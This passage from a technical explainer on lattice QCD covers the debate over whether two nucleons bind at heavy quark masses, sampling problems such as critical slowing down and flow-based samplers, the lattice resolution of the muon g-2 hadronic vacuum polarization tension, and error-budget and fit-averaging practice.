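For A nucleons, the exponent is A times as large. With two nucleons at the real quark masses, another femtometre takes about 3 million times as many samples. Heavier quarks ease the problem because they raise the pion's mass proportionally more than the nucleon's. Bulava and colleagues used a pion of about 710 MeV and a nucleon of about 1,600 MeV, which lowers the factor to about 56,000.

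### Do two nucleons bind?

In nature, a neutron and a proton bind into a deuteron, the simplest compound nucleus, with a binding energy of 2.2 MeV. Two neutrons (a "dineutron") narrowly fail to bind. Lattice physicists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether either pair binds when the quarks are heavier than in nature.

The energy they need is about 0.1 per cent of the total. The excited states are also very close together, because giving two nucleons in a box slightly more relative momentum adds little energy. Bulava and colleagues put the gaps at 20 to 50 MeV for typical boxes. The lightest state would then dominate only after 4 to 10 fm, but the signal is already poor at about 2 fm. By the formula above, extending the signal from 2 to 4 fm would take about 3 billion times as many samples, even with their heavy quarks.

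Physicists therefore have to extract the answer from short times. *Two-Nucleon Bound States in Quenched Lattice QCD* (2011) looked for one energy level slightly below the mass of two separate nucleons and another slightly above it, the pattern expected from a bound state. It found that the deuteron was bound at a pion mass of 800 MeV. According to *Bound states of multi-nucleon channels in N_f=2+1 lattice QCD* (2012), the dineutron was bound too, and other groups had reported bound pairs at a pion mass of 810 MeV and possible ones at 390 MeV.

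Most of this early work used asymmetric correlation functions, which created all six quarks close together, as a "hexaquark", but removed them as two nucleons with definite momenta. This takes less computing than creating two separate nucleons, which requires quark propagators from every point in space. But energy levels can then contribute with negative weights, whereas identical operators at both ends make every weight positive. Negative and positive contributions can cancel in a way that looks like a single steady energy.

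Bulava and colleagues built an example with five energy levels and weights of both signs. Its apparent energy stays between 0.015 and 0.017 lattice units below the true energy from time step 10 to step 20, so it looks like a reliable plateau. At step 60 it is still 0.006 too low. They used the example to illustrate how the early groups could have misread their data, without claiming that those groups had.

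HAL QCD, a Japanese collaboration, instead calculates a potential between the nucleons from how the correlation function varies with their separation, and it found no bound states. At first, other physicists attributed the disagreement to uncontrolled errors in this method. HAL QCD in turn questioned the bound-state results. *Are two nucleons bound in lattice QCD for heavy quark masses?* (Iritani, Aoki and colleagues, 2017), for example, checked them against Lüscher's formula, which relates the energies of particles in a finite box to how they scatter.

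### Variational calculations

A third approach, often called variational, uses many operators and calculates the correlation function between every pair. Diagonalising the resulting matrix gives combinations of operators that each mainly produce one energy level. With ten well-chosen operators, the leading contamination comes from the eleventh level instead of the second, so it disappears sooner. *A variational study of two-nucleon systems with lattice QCD* (2021) used this method at a pion mass of 806 MeV and obtained upper limits on the energies. It described the overall picture as inconclusive because it had only one lattice spacing and one box size.

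Bulava and colleagues then applied all three approaches to the same 1,490 configurations, with a pion mass of 714 MeV. The variational analysis excluded a bound deuteron at more than five standard deviations and a bound dineutron at more than two and a half. Adding a hexaquark operator on a subset of the configurations produced one extra level high in the spectrum and left the low levels unchanged. The HAL QCD potential agreed qualitatively with the variational results.

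Defenders of the older results argue that a variational calculation can miss a state that its operators barely produce. In one toy model, two operators each overlap slightly with a bound state but otherwise produce entirely different states, so the asymmetric correlation function between them contains only the bound state and gives its energy exactly. Bulava and colleagues replied that this depends on some overlaps being exactly zero. If those overlaps are small but nonzero, the other states dominate at intermediate times and the advantage disappears.

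NPLQCD, which had published some of the early bound-state results, returned to the question in *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of multi-hadron systems* (Detmold, Grebe and colleagues, 2026). The collaboration used 21 million quark sources, ten times as many as earlier studies of two-baryon energies, at a pion mass of about 800 MeV. The table converts the paper's 68 per cent ranges into percentages of the mass of two separate nucleons. A negative energy does not by itself mean the pair is bound, because attraction lowers the energy in a finite box even when the pair would separate in open space.

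| Operators and assumption | Deuteron channel | Dineutron channel |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric; operators isolate the lowest state | −0.83 to −0.79% | −0.66 to −0.62% |
| Symmetric matrix; operators isolate the lowest states | −0.26 to −0.24% | −0.20 to −0.18% |
| Symmetric matrix; no unseen states below a chosen energy | −0.36 to −0.23% | −0.29 to −0.17% |
| Symmetric matrix; neither assumption | −1.8 to +1.3% | −1.5 to +1.2% |

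The values in the first two rows differ by far more than five standard deviations, so at least one of their assumptions is false. The last row is consistent with both, but its uncertainty range is too wide to be useful.

Detmold and colleagues also generated artificial data from two invented spectra, one with a single lowest level and the other with a bound state just below a second level. With noise like that of the real calculation, every analysis gave practically the same output for both. The two became distinguishable only with much less noise. They concluded that the lowest two-nucleon states remain unresolved without assumptions about the spectrum, and that more samples alone are unlikely to settle many such questions.

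This result weakens the claim to have excluded bound states, but it does not make the old evidence for them more reliable. Detmold and colleagues found that the state in the asymmetric data was still changing over the available times, which casts doubt on the low energy in the first row. A hidden bound state remains possible, but no calculation with symmetric operators has found one.

### Towards the real quark masses

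Two groups have since moved to lighter quarks. *Two-nucleon systems at m_π≈292 MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) found "virtual states" in both channels, meaning that the nucleons attract each other but not quite strongly enough to bind. In *Two-nucleon scattering amplitudes at light quark masses from lattice QCD* (2026), Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues reached pion masses of about 280 and 200 MeV. They are part of the BaSc collaboration, like Bulava's group, and describe an emerging consensus that two nucleons do not bind at the heavy masses studied so far.

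They reduced the noise by taking many measurements on each configuration. At the lighter mass they had only 265 configurations but placed sources at 96 time slices on each. They also used distillation, which smooths the quark fields by keeping only the patterns that vary most slowly in space. A quark field on their 64³ grid has 786,432 colour components at each time slice, and they kept 160 patterns. Part of the work ran on QUDA-LapH, the GPU program that Clark, Hanlon and colleagues had written.

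The results favour virtual states at both masses, but only by a little more than one standard deviation. *Quark-mass dependence of two-nucleon scattering* (2026), a companion letter, combines these results with experimental values at the real quark masses, using an approximate theory of nuclear forces. Two versions of that theory give 213 ± 13 and 228 ± 13 MeV for the pion mass above which the deuteron is no longer bound. These values fit the absence of binding at 700 to 800 MeV, but they imply a bound deuteron at 200 MeV, where the lattice result slightly favours a virtual state. Both new ensembles have the same lattice spacing, and the group considers the resulting grid error its main remaining uncertainty. Detmold and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, nobody had calculated a two-nucleon system at the real quark masses.

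### Multilevel sampling

Averaging over more sources and choosing better operators don't stop the noise from growing exponentially relative to the signal. Multilevel sampling is designed to slow that growth, using the fact that distant parts of the grid affect each other only through what lies between them.

Suppose a quantity is the product of one factor measured in the early half of the grid and another measured in the late half. The program freezes the links on the boundary between the halves and generates n new fields on each side. Any early field can be paired with any late one, so n updates of the grid provide n² combinations. As long as fluctuations within the halves dominate, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The program then changes the boundary and repeats, because the result must also be averaged over boundaries.

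If the method worked perfectly with two regions, another femtometre for a nucleon at the real quark masses would take about 42 times as many samples, instead of 1,700 times. More regions would reduce that factor further. The method suits gluons better than quarks, because the quark determinant and propagators depend on the whole grid. Physicists first have to split the determinant and propagators approximately into factors that each depend on one region, then correct for the remainder.

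### Critical slowing down and frozen topology

The second barrier is that the simulation moves slowly between different gluon fields. The autocorrelation time, τ, measures how long a quantity stays correlated with its earlier values, so a run of length T contains about T/(2τ) independent samples. As the lattice spacing a shrinks, τ grows, which physicists call critical slowing down. *Topological susceptibility and the sampling of field space in N_f=2 lattice QCD* (2014) gives the expected growth for many quantities as 1/a², so halving the spacing requires a run four times as long, on top of the extra work per trajectory.

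The topological charge is much worse. It is a whole number that counts how many times the gluon field twists around itself, somewhat like the number of twists in a closed belt. In continuous space, no smooth change can alter it. On a coarse grid, the field can gain or lose a twist by slipping between grid points, but this becomes rarer as the grid gets finer. HMC changes the field in small steps, so on a fine grid the simulation can stay at one value of the charge, in one "topological sector", for the whole run.

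Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta found in *Investigating the critical slowing down of QCD simulations* (2009) that the autocorrelation time of the topological charge rises dramatically below a lattice spacing of about 0.08 fm. Their *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations* (2010) notes that precise work on charm quarks needs spacings down to at least 0.04 fm. Of the quantities compared in that paper, only the topological charge slowed down very severely. If its autocorrelation time grew as the fifth power of the inverse spacing, going from 0.08 to 0.04 fm would require a run 32 times as long.

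A frozen simulation can also give error bars that are too small. If a quantity depends weakly on a slow pattern in the field, its values fluctuate in the usual way around a slightly wrong average, and the run is too short to show the drift. The usual error estimate adds up the measured correlations between earlier and later values, stopping where they can't be distinguished from noise. Schaefer and colleagues add a slowly decaying tail beyond that point, with a decay time taken from the slowest quantity they can measure. This makes the error bar more realistic but doesn't speed up the simulation.

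Open boundaries help the simulation itself. Most calculations join the last time step to the first, which makes the belt a closed loop. Leaving the two ends free lets twists slide off, so the charge can change smoothly. But the ends distort the field near them, so physicists discard measurements there.

*Scale setting for N_f=3+1 QCD* (2020) used open boundaries and reports that the charge moved freely. The autocorrelation time was about 32 ± 12 units of HMC's fictitious time for the square of the charge, and 140 ± 84 for t₀, a quantity used to determine the lattice spacing. A run of 10,000 units would contain about 160 independent values of the squared charge and about 36 of t₀. Open boundaries removed the freezing but not the ordinary slowing down, which still grew as 1/a².

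A different proposal, Riemannian manifold HMC, changes HMC's motion. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) traces the slowing down to forces that differ greatly between short-wavelength and long-wavelength patterns in the field. Riemannian manifold HMC gives these patterns different speeds so that the long ones no longer lag behind. Early results suggested that it might greatly reduce or even eliminate critical slowing down in small boxes.

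### Neural networks that propose whole fields

Since 2019, physicists have also tried to avoid small steps altogether with flow-based samplers. The program draws a set of random numbers z from a simple distribution r(z), and a neural network turns them into a complete gluon field U = f(z). The network is built to be reversible, so the probability q of producing a given field is known exactly:

q(U) = r(z) / |det(∂f/∂z)|

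Training adjusts the network to make q(U) as close as possible to the correct weight, exp(−S(U)), up to a constant. It does this by minimising the average of log q(U) + S(U) over fields that the network itself produces, so it needs no existing ensemble. A Metropolis test then corrects the remaining mismatch. It accepts a new field U′ in place of U with probability

min(1, [exp(−S(U′)) q(U)] / [exp(−S(U)) q(U′)])

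Each proposal is independent of the last, so the simulation can jump directly from one topological sector to another.

Flows become harder to use as the grid grows. Small errors in q accumulate over all the sites, so for a network of fixed accuracy per site, the variance of log q + S grows in proportion to the volume. If log q + S follows a bell curve with variance σ², weighting the proposals correctly leaves a fraction exp(−σ²) of them as effective samples. A network with σ² = 1 on an 8⁴ grid would keep 37 per cent. On a 16⁴ grid, which has sixteen times as many sites, it would keep about one in 9 million. HMC avoids this by taking shorter steps on larger grids, but a flow has to become more accurate at every site, which requires a larger network or longer training. A flow that works well on a small grid can therefore be impractical at the size of a modern ensemble.

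Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues still described HMC as the standard method in 2022 and mentioned machine-learned sampling only as one research direction. A late 2025 review by Krieg and colleagues cites flow-based samplers as a sign that AI-accelerated algorithms have arrived, but gives no performance figures for these samplers in QCD. This suggests that flows remain a research method and that production runs still use HMC.

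## The muon's magnetic moment, a test against experiment

The muon is a short-lived particle like the electron but 207 times heavier. For twenty years, its measured magnetism seemed to disagree with theory. In 2020 a lattice calculation changed how physicists see this disagreement by contradicting the theoretical value, which relied on decades of collision data. Most of the evidence since then has supported the lattice result. Noise at long times and the need for fine grids were also among the main obstacles in this calculation.

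### The anomaly and where its uncertainty comes from

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet. The number g relates the magnet's strength to the muon's spin, charge and mass. Dirac's equation for a single particle gives g = 2 exactly, but virtual particles around the muon raise it slightly. Physicists quote the excess as the anomalous magnetic moment, a_μ = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.001166.

Undiscovered particles would contribute to a_μ too. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, predicts a value for a_μ, so a measurement that clearly differs from it would be evidence of something new. Physicists know the electron's anomaly about 1,000 times more precisely, but the muon's is about 40,000 times as sensitive to many kinds of new physics because the muon is heavier, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127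 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025).

The experiment, at Fermilab near Chicago, stores muons in a magnetic ring 7.1 metres in radius. If g were exactly 2, a muon's spin would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. The anomaly makes the spin turn slightly faster. When the muons decay into positrons, the number of high-energy positrons rises and falls at a frequency equal to the difference between the two rates.

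The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group founded in 2017 to agree on a single prediction, publishes its results in "White Papers". The second, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), gives the following contributions, in units of 10⁻¹⁰.

| Contribution | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 11,658,471.88 | 0.02 |
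| Weak force | 15.44 | 0.04 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 704.5 | 6.1 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 11.55 | 0.99 |
| Standard Model total | 11,659,203.3 | 6.2 |
| Measured world average | 11,659,207.15 | 1.45 |

Hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP) is the effect of virtual quarks and gluons on a photon. A photon that the muon emits and reabsorbs can briefly turn into a quark and an antiquark. This happens mostly at low energies, where perturbation theory fails. HVP makes up only 0.006 per cent of a_μ but causes nearly all the uncertainty in the prediction. Its largest part, the leading-order term, is 713.2, and smaller corrections bring the HVP total down to 704.5. Unless stated otherwise, the HVP values below are for the leading-order term and in the same units.

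### Collision data or a correlation function

The older way to obtain HVP uses measurements. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they form a photon that can turn into real hadrons, and the rate at which this happens determines how virtual hadrons affect a photon near a muon. The relation is an integral over the square of the collision energy, s:

a_μ(HVP) = (α m_μ / 3π)² ∫ R(s) K̂(s) / s² ds

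Here α is the electromagnetic coupling, m_μ is the muon's mass, R(s) is the measured rate of hadron production relative to a standard rate, and K̂(s) is a known function that varies slowly. Because of the factor 1/s², the same R counts about one-sixteenth as much at twice the energy.

The most important process is therefore the simple, low-energy production of two pions, which peaks near the mass of the rho meson. Hoecker (2010), in *The Hadronic Contribution to the Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, notes that decays of the tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, also provide two-pion data. These data need corrections for electromagnetism and for the difference between the up and down quark masses.

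A lattice calculation starts from a correlation function C(t), like the one for a meson's mass but with the quark and antiquark in the combination that couples to a photon. The mass depends only on the rate at which C(t) falls, but HVP needs the whole curve:

a_μ(HVP) = α² ∫ K(t) C(t) dt

The weight K(t) depends only on the muon's mass, and physicists can calculate it without a simulation. It grows roughly as t⁴ at short times and as t² at long times.

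The two methods should give exactly the same answer, because C(t) is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each energy at which the photon can turn into hadrons, and R(s) gives their sizes. But the lattice calculation uses no collision data, only the few measured quantities that fix its parameters.

### Why half a per cent is hard

The first White Paper's value and the value that would match the muon experiment differ by about 3 per cent, so a lattice calculation needs an error well below 1 per cent to distinguish them. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) recall in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that earlier lattice results agreed with both values because their errors were so large. An early calculation, *Leading-order hadronic contribution to g-2 from lattice QCD* (2011), included only the up and down quarks.

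The BMW collaboration, which published the 2008 hadron spectrum calculation, published lattice values for HVP in 2017 and 2020. *Leading hadronic contribution to the muon magnetic moment from lattice QCD* (Borsanyi, Fodor and colleagues, 2020) lists how the errors changed.

| Source of error | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite size of the box | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Extrapolation to zero lattice spacing | 8.0 | 4.1 |
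| Statistics | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Electromagnetism and unequal quark masses | 5.1 | 1.4 |

These are usually combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives totals of about 18 for 2017 and 5.5 for 2020. Removing the statistical error in 2017 would have reduced the total only from 18 to 16.5, so more samples of the same kind would have achieved little.

The size of the box matters more for HVP than for a hadron's mass. A common rule requires the length of the box times the pion's mass to be at least 4. BMW's 6 fm boxes satisfy this rule, but their finite size was still the largest source of error in 2017. For its 2020 result, the group ran simulations in an 11 fm box, measured directly how much the result changed, and checked that change against three models of how pions behave in a box.

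BMW had to extrapolate its results to zero lattice spacing, which is difficult for the staggered quarks it used because their copies mix. It also needed the spacing to convert the muon's mass into lattice units. A 1 per cent error in the spacing causes an error of about 2 per cent in HVP, so the group had to determine the spacing to a few parts in a thousand, which it did using the mass of the Omega baryon.

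Noise is worst at long times, where C(t) is small but K(t) is large. BMW accumulated more than 20,000 configurations in its 6 fm boxes. It also treated the low modes of the Dirac operator exactly during measurement, much as deflation does in a solver. This can make the HVP estimate about ten times more accurate, an improvement that would otherwise take about a hundred times as many samples.

Finally, the up and down quarks differ in mass and electric charge, which requires corrections that are small but significant at this precision. The group expanded the result to first order in the mass difference and to the lowest order in the charges, and measured most of the necessary derivatives on configurations generated with equal masses and no electromagnetism.

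### The 2020 disagreement

Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a_μ to 0.54 parts per million in the early 2000s and found it higher than predicted. The discrepancy persisted as the data improved. Davier (2016), in *Update of the Hadronic Vacuum Polarisation Contribution to the muon g-2*, obtained 692.6 ± 3.3 from collision data, which left the full prediction 3.6 standard deviations below the measurement. The first White Paper, Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, also used collision data and gave a combined value of 693.1 ± 4.0. When Fermilab's first measurement confirmed Brookhaven's in 2021, the discrepancy grew to 4.2 standard deviations.

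BMW's result, which *Nature* also published in 2021, was 707.5 ± 5.5. This was only about 2 per cent above the White Paper's value (*Theoretical summary of Moriond 2022*, 2022), but the difference removed most of the disagreement with the muon experiments and created a new one between the lattice and the collision data.

That disagreement was only a little over two standard deviations. Borsanyi and colleagues noted that physicists usually want three before they claim evidence of something new. They also wrote that they had no reason to think several independent collision experiments shared a bias, and they asked other groups to confirm or refute the result with different types of lattice quark.

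### Windows in time

Other groups could test part of the result long before they could match its total precision. The RBC and UKQCD collaborations had proposed dividing the integral over t into "windows" with smooth edges. The most useful window runs from 0.4 to 1.0 fm and contains about a third of the total. It avoids the shorter times, where errors from the grid are worse, and the longer ones, where noise and errors from the finite box are worse. Because each energy contributes a known exponential to C(t), physicists can also calculate the same window from collision data.

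In this window, BMW's 2020 lattice value was 3.7 standard deviations above the value from collision data, whereas the totals differed by only about two. BMW's value agreed with one of two existing lattice results to within 0.2 standard deviations but differed from the other by 2.2.

Later lattice results agreed much better. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) compares its new value for the main part of the window, the contribution from the up and down quarks, with eight other lattice calculations, seven of them from outside BMW. All eight agree with it to within one standard deviation. The value from the collision data used in 2020 differs from it by 4.3 standard deviations.

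The groups put quarks on the grid in several ways, including Wilson, twisted-mass, overlap and staggered quarks. Each type has different grid errors, so the results would be unlikely to agree if an error specific to one type had shifted its answer. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the disputed fourth root of the staggered determinant caused BMW's high value.

### CMD-3 and the split among experiments

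In 2023 CMD-3, an experiment at the VEPP-2000 collider in Novosibirsk, released a measurement of the two-pion process. The detector had more than twice the momentum resolution of its predecessor, CMD-2. It measured a higher rate than the earlier experiments had, and the HVP value calculated from that rate was close to the lattice results.

Boccaletti and colleagues compare their lattice value for the full 0.4 to 1.0 fm window, 236.3 ± 0.6, with values that each use a single source of two-pion data.

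| Source of two-pion data | Difference from the lattice value (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| KLOE, Italy | 6.2 |
| BaBar, United States | 3.5 |
| Tau decays | 2.7 |
| CMD-3, Russia | 1.3 |

Another group's analysis of the tau data makes the difference in the third row even smaller. The experiments' results differ mainly at energies near the rho meson's mass, where the two-pion rate is highest.

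Nobody has yet explained the disagreement. KLOE and BaBar used collisions in which the electron or positron first emitted a photon, leaving less energy to make pions. This lets a collider running at one energy cover a range of lower energies. CMD-3 instead changed the collider's energy in steps. Both methods need corrections for additional photons, and Boccaletti and colleagues suspect that how physicists calculate these corrections explains part of the difference. But Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any data set.

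### The switch to lattice values

The first White Paper had increased its error to allow for smaller tensions among the experiments. The second White Paper concluded that, with CMD-3 included, no average of the collision data would be meaningful, so it gave no value from them. Instead it averaged lattice results from more than a dozen papers published since 2020 and obtained 713.2 ± 6.1.

This raised the recommended HVP by 20.1, five times the uncertainty quoted in 2020. The Theory Initiative also accepted a larger error, 0.9 per cent instead of 0.6, because it no longer trusted the smaller one.

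Aliberti and colleagues posted the White Paper on 28 May 2025, and Fermilab announced its final measurement on 3 June. The experiment used more than 2.5 times as much data as its earlier results and reached a precision of 127 parts per billion. Combining its result with Brookhaven's gives a world average with a precision of 124 parts per billion, more than four times better than Brookhaven's alone. The measured value exceeds the Standard Model prediction by (3.8 ± 6.3) × 10⁻¹⁰, so there is no longer a significant discrepancy.

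### A hybrid value at 0.48 per cent

BMW joined with DMZ, a group that specialises in collision data, to reduce the error further. Boccaletti and colleagues posted the result in 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026. They added ensembles with a spacing of 0.048 fm, down from 0.064 fm for the finest grid in 2020. The main grid error is proportional to the square of the spacing, so this nearly halved it on the finest grid. They also extrapolated each of four time windows to zero spacing separately, since the grid affects short and long times differently. They analysed the data blind, without knowing the true values until the end.

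The calculation is a hybrid because collision and tau data replace the lattice beyond 2.8 fm. This tail makes up less than 5 per cent of the total, but the lattice signal is very noisy there and the finite size of the simulated box has a large effect. The experiments disagree overall, but they agree well at energies below the rho peak, which contribute most of the tail. The group repeated the analysis without the most extreme experiments, and the resulting uncertainty was about a tenth of the final error. The lattice and the data also agreed on the part of the tail where the group compared them.

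The finer grid reduced the uncertainty on the main contribution, from the up and down quarks, by 37 per cent, and using data for the tail reduced it by another 22 per cent. The final value is 715.1 ± 3.4.

These values can be compared with experiment by subtracting every other contribution from the measured a_μ. If there is no new physics and the 2025 White Paper's values for the other contributions are right, HVP should be about 717.0 ± 1.8.

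| Source | Method | HVP | Difference from 717.0 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues (2020) | Collision data | 693.1 ± 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Borsanyi and colleagues (2020) | Lattice | 707.5 ± 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Aliberti and colleagues (2025) | Average of lattice results | 713.2 ± 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Boccaletti and colleagues (2024) | Lattice with data for the tail | 715.1 ± 3.4 | 0.5 |

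Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. If they still relied on the 2020 value from collision data, the difference between the predicted magnetic moment and Fermilab's final measurement would exceed that threshold.

### The computing behind the result

The finest grid has 128³ × 192 points, or about 400 million, and the group generated about 5,000 configurations on it. Boccaletti and colleagues estimate that the new spacing alone took nearly as much computation as the whole 2020 calculation. They used thirteen supercomputers in Germany, France, Italy, Finland and Australia, including JUPITER and LUMI, and ran some of the measurements with the QUDA library.

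With the algorithms of 2001, even an exascale machine probably could not have produced this ensemble in a reasonable time. The Berlin formula from that year gives about 17 million teraflop-years for 1,000 independent configurations with real quark masses, a 6 fm box and this spacing. That is 17 years on JUPITER at its full Linpack speed, and lattice programs sustain much less than that. The figure is only a rough guide, because the formula describes a different type of quark and is applied here far outside the range of its data.

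### The next-order correction

The 2025 White Paper still used collision data for the smaller HVP corrections. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) reports a lattice calculation of the largest of these, the next-to-leading-order term, which involves an additional photon, lepton loop or quark loop. The result is −10.16 ± 0.06, an error of 0.6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in an earlier exploratory lattice calculation.

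This term is easier to calculate precisely than the leading one. A shorter account, *Lattice determination of the higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026), explains that diagrams with extra photons or muon loops contribute negatively overall, while those with electron loops contribute positively. The weights of these two groups nearly cancel at long times, where the noise and the effect of the box are worst. Times beyond about 1 fm contribute only a third of the main part of the correction, compared with about two-thirds of the leading-order term.

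The result is 1.4 standard deviations below the White Paper's −9.96 ± 0.13 and 4.6 standard deviations from a 2019 estimate based on collision data without CMD-3. It changes the total prediction by only about 0.2, compared with an error of 6.2. The 4.6 standard deviation disagreement is not independent evidence against the older data, because the correction depends on the same C(t) as the leading term. If C(t) disagrees with those data in one integral, it is likely to disagree in the other.

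### Did simulation correct experiment?

Fermilab confirmed Brookhaven's measurement, so the doubt fell on the prediction, which depended on other experiments. In 2020, BMW's calculation implied that the combined value from those experiments was too low. CMD-3 reported a higher rate about three years later. This counts in favour of the lattice, because nobody could have adjusted BMW's calculation to match a result that had not yet been released.

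But no one has found a mistake in the KLOE or BaBar measurements. For now, lattice QCD agrees with one collision experiment, CMD-3, and disagrees with others. The case for the lattice result would be much stronger if someone confirmed an error in the older analyses, or if new measurements agreed with CMD-3.

Agreement with the measured a_μ cannot replace such a check. Physicists compare a_μ with theory to find out whether unknown particles contribute. If they did, a correct HVP would leave a gap between the predicted and measured values. Trusting a lattice value because it matches the measurement therefore assumes that no unknown particles contribute. Comparisons between lattice groups provide better evidence for the lattice value.

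Those comparisons are strongest for the 0.4 to 1.0 fm window, which leaves about two-thirds of HVP less well tested. Only BMW, a group in Mainz, and RBC/UKQCD have produced precise totals. The Mainz and RBC/UKQCD results came later and support BMW's value, with larger errors. BMW's value rose by 7.6 ± 5.2 between 2020 and 2024, about 1.5 standard deviations. That shift is not unusual, but it is twice the error of the new result.

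Electromagnetic corrections are another weak point. In *Field-theoretic versus data-driven evaluations of electromagnetic corrections to hadronic vacuum polarization*, Biloshytskyi, Erb and colleagues (2025) studied the contribution of a neutral pion together with a photon. Collision data give 4.38, while the type of calculation that matches the lattice definition gives about 0.37. They explain the difference with a simplified model, in which related corrections contained in the purely hadronic processes largely cancel the larger value. Adding the collision-data value to a lattice result could therefore introduce an error of about 4, more than the total uncertainty of the hybrid calculation.

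A method that uses neither a lattice nor collision data would be a useful check. *Hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to a_μ from functional methods* (Miramontes, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method, solving approximate equations for quarks and photons in continuous space, and obtains 710.0 ± 14.5. The central value is close to the lattice results, but the error is so large that the 2020 value from collision data is only about 1.1 standard deviations away.

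The prediction is also still about four times less precise than the measurement. With the White Paper's errors, a contribution from unknown particles as large as 16 would be within two standard deviations. That is more than half the 27.4 by which Davier's 2016 prediction fell short of experiment. To match Fermilab's precision, theorists would need to know HVP to about 0.2 per cent and reduce the error on light-by-light scattering.

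Several experiments are analysing or collecting new collision data, and theorists are improving the corrections for additional photons. MUonE, a proposed experiment, would instead measure HVP by scattering muons off electrons. Physicists at the J-PARC laboratory in Japan are preparing to measure the muon's anomaly with a largely different method from Fermilab's.

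## How results are checked: error budgets, blinding and FLAG averages

After its simulations finish, a lattice group still has to choose which time separations to fit, which formula to extrapolate with, and which ensembles to exclude as too coarse or too small. Usually several choices are defensible but give slightly different answers, and the people choosing often know what others expect. When the RBC and UKQCD collaborations updated their value for the 0.4 to 1.0 fm window of HVP, a low result would have agreed with the collision data and a high one with BMW's lattice value. Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2023), in *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization*, considered it crucial to hide the answer from themselves until they had settled the analysis.

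### One error budget, line by line

Boccaletti and colleagues quote their hybrid HVP value as 715.1(2.5)(2.3), in units of 10⁻¹⁰. The first bracket is the statistical error and the second the systematic error. They trace the uncertainty to five sources:

- Statistics. The group ran mock analyses to find out which ensembles most needed more samples, and added samples on the finest grids in particular.
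- Continuum extrapolation. When the group added up its separately extrapolated time windows, it allowed for the correlations between them.
- Finite volume. Using collision data for the longest times halved the correction for the size of the box and reduced its uncertainty to about a third.
- Scale setting. The group switched from the mass of the Omega baryon to the decay rate of the pion and kept the Omega as a cross-check.
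- Isospin breaking (electromagnetism and unequal quark masses). The error rose slightly from 2020, because the pion's decay rate is more sensitive to these effects than the Omega's mass.

The last two lines show that one choice can reduce one error and increase another. The labels also overlap, because the isospin-breaking error includes a statistical part of 0.16 per cent of HVP, or about 1.1, and the finite-volume error includes one of 0.08 per cent.

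The errors of 2.5 and 2.3 combine to 3.4 when added in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares. This assumes that the two errors are independent; if they always moved together, the total would be 4.8. Correlations also matter when comparing results. The uncertainty of 5.2 on the rise since BMW's 2020 value assumes that some of the systematic errors in the two calculations are unrelated. If those errors are fully correlated, the uncertainty falls to 4.5, because shared errors cancel in a difference, and the rise is 1.7 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

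Scale setting can have a large effect on the errors. Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2024), in *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2*, calculated the main contribution from times beyond 1 fm in two ways from the same ensembles. With the Omega's mass as input, they obtained 413.6(6.0)(2.9). With a length called w₀, which they fixed at BMW's value and treated as exact, they obtained 411.4(4.3)(2.4). They attribute the larger errors in the first result to their limited knowledge of the Omega's mass on their lattices.

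An error estimate is itself uncertain. The finest ensemble in the 2023 RBC/UKQCD calculation had only 33 configurations, so the usual estimate of the statistical error would be uncertain by about an eighth. Blum and colleagues improved the estimate by using the fact that distant parts of one configuration are nearly independent.

### Averaging over many fits

Instead of choosing one fit, physicists often run many and average the results. A widely used weight for each fit comes from the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

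w ∝ exp(−(χ² + 2k)/2)

Here χ² measures how far the fit is from the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The 2k term penalises formulas with more parameters, because extra parameters alone can make a formula match the data more closely.

As an invented example, suppose a group extrapolates to zero spacing with a straight line and with a curve. The line has two parameters and a χ² of 5, and gives 710. The curve has three parameters and a χ² of 4, and gives 718. Weights of 0.62 for the line and 0.38 for the curve give an average of 713.0. The weighted spread of the two results around this average, 3.9, becomes the systematic error from the choice of formula.

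*Variance Reduction and Cluster Decomposition* (2017) also describes how to get the statistical error. The program builds artificial ensembles by drawing configurations at random from the real one, with repeats. It performs all the fits on each artificial ensemble and averages the results, and the scatter of these averages is the statistical error. In *Leading order mesonic and baryonic SU(3) low energy constants* (2022), the program instead puts the results from 500 artificial ensembles per fit into one weighted histogram, whose width gives a single error that covers both kinds of error.

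Groups differ in the range of analyses they average. In 2024 Blum and colleagues combined eight fits, from four formulas and two ways of normalising the data. They averaged the fits with AIC weights, with weights based on χ² alone and with equal weights, and got consistent results. Beltran and colleagues included four versions of their data in the average for the next-order correction. The versions used different lattice definitions of the electric current and different corrections for grid errors, but should all agree at zero lattice spacing.

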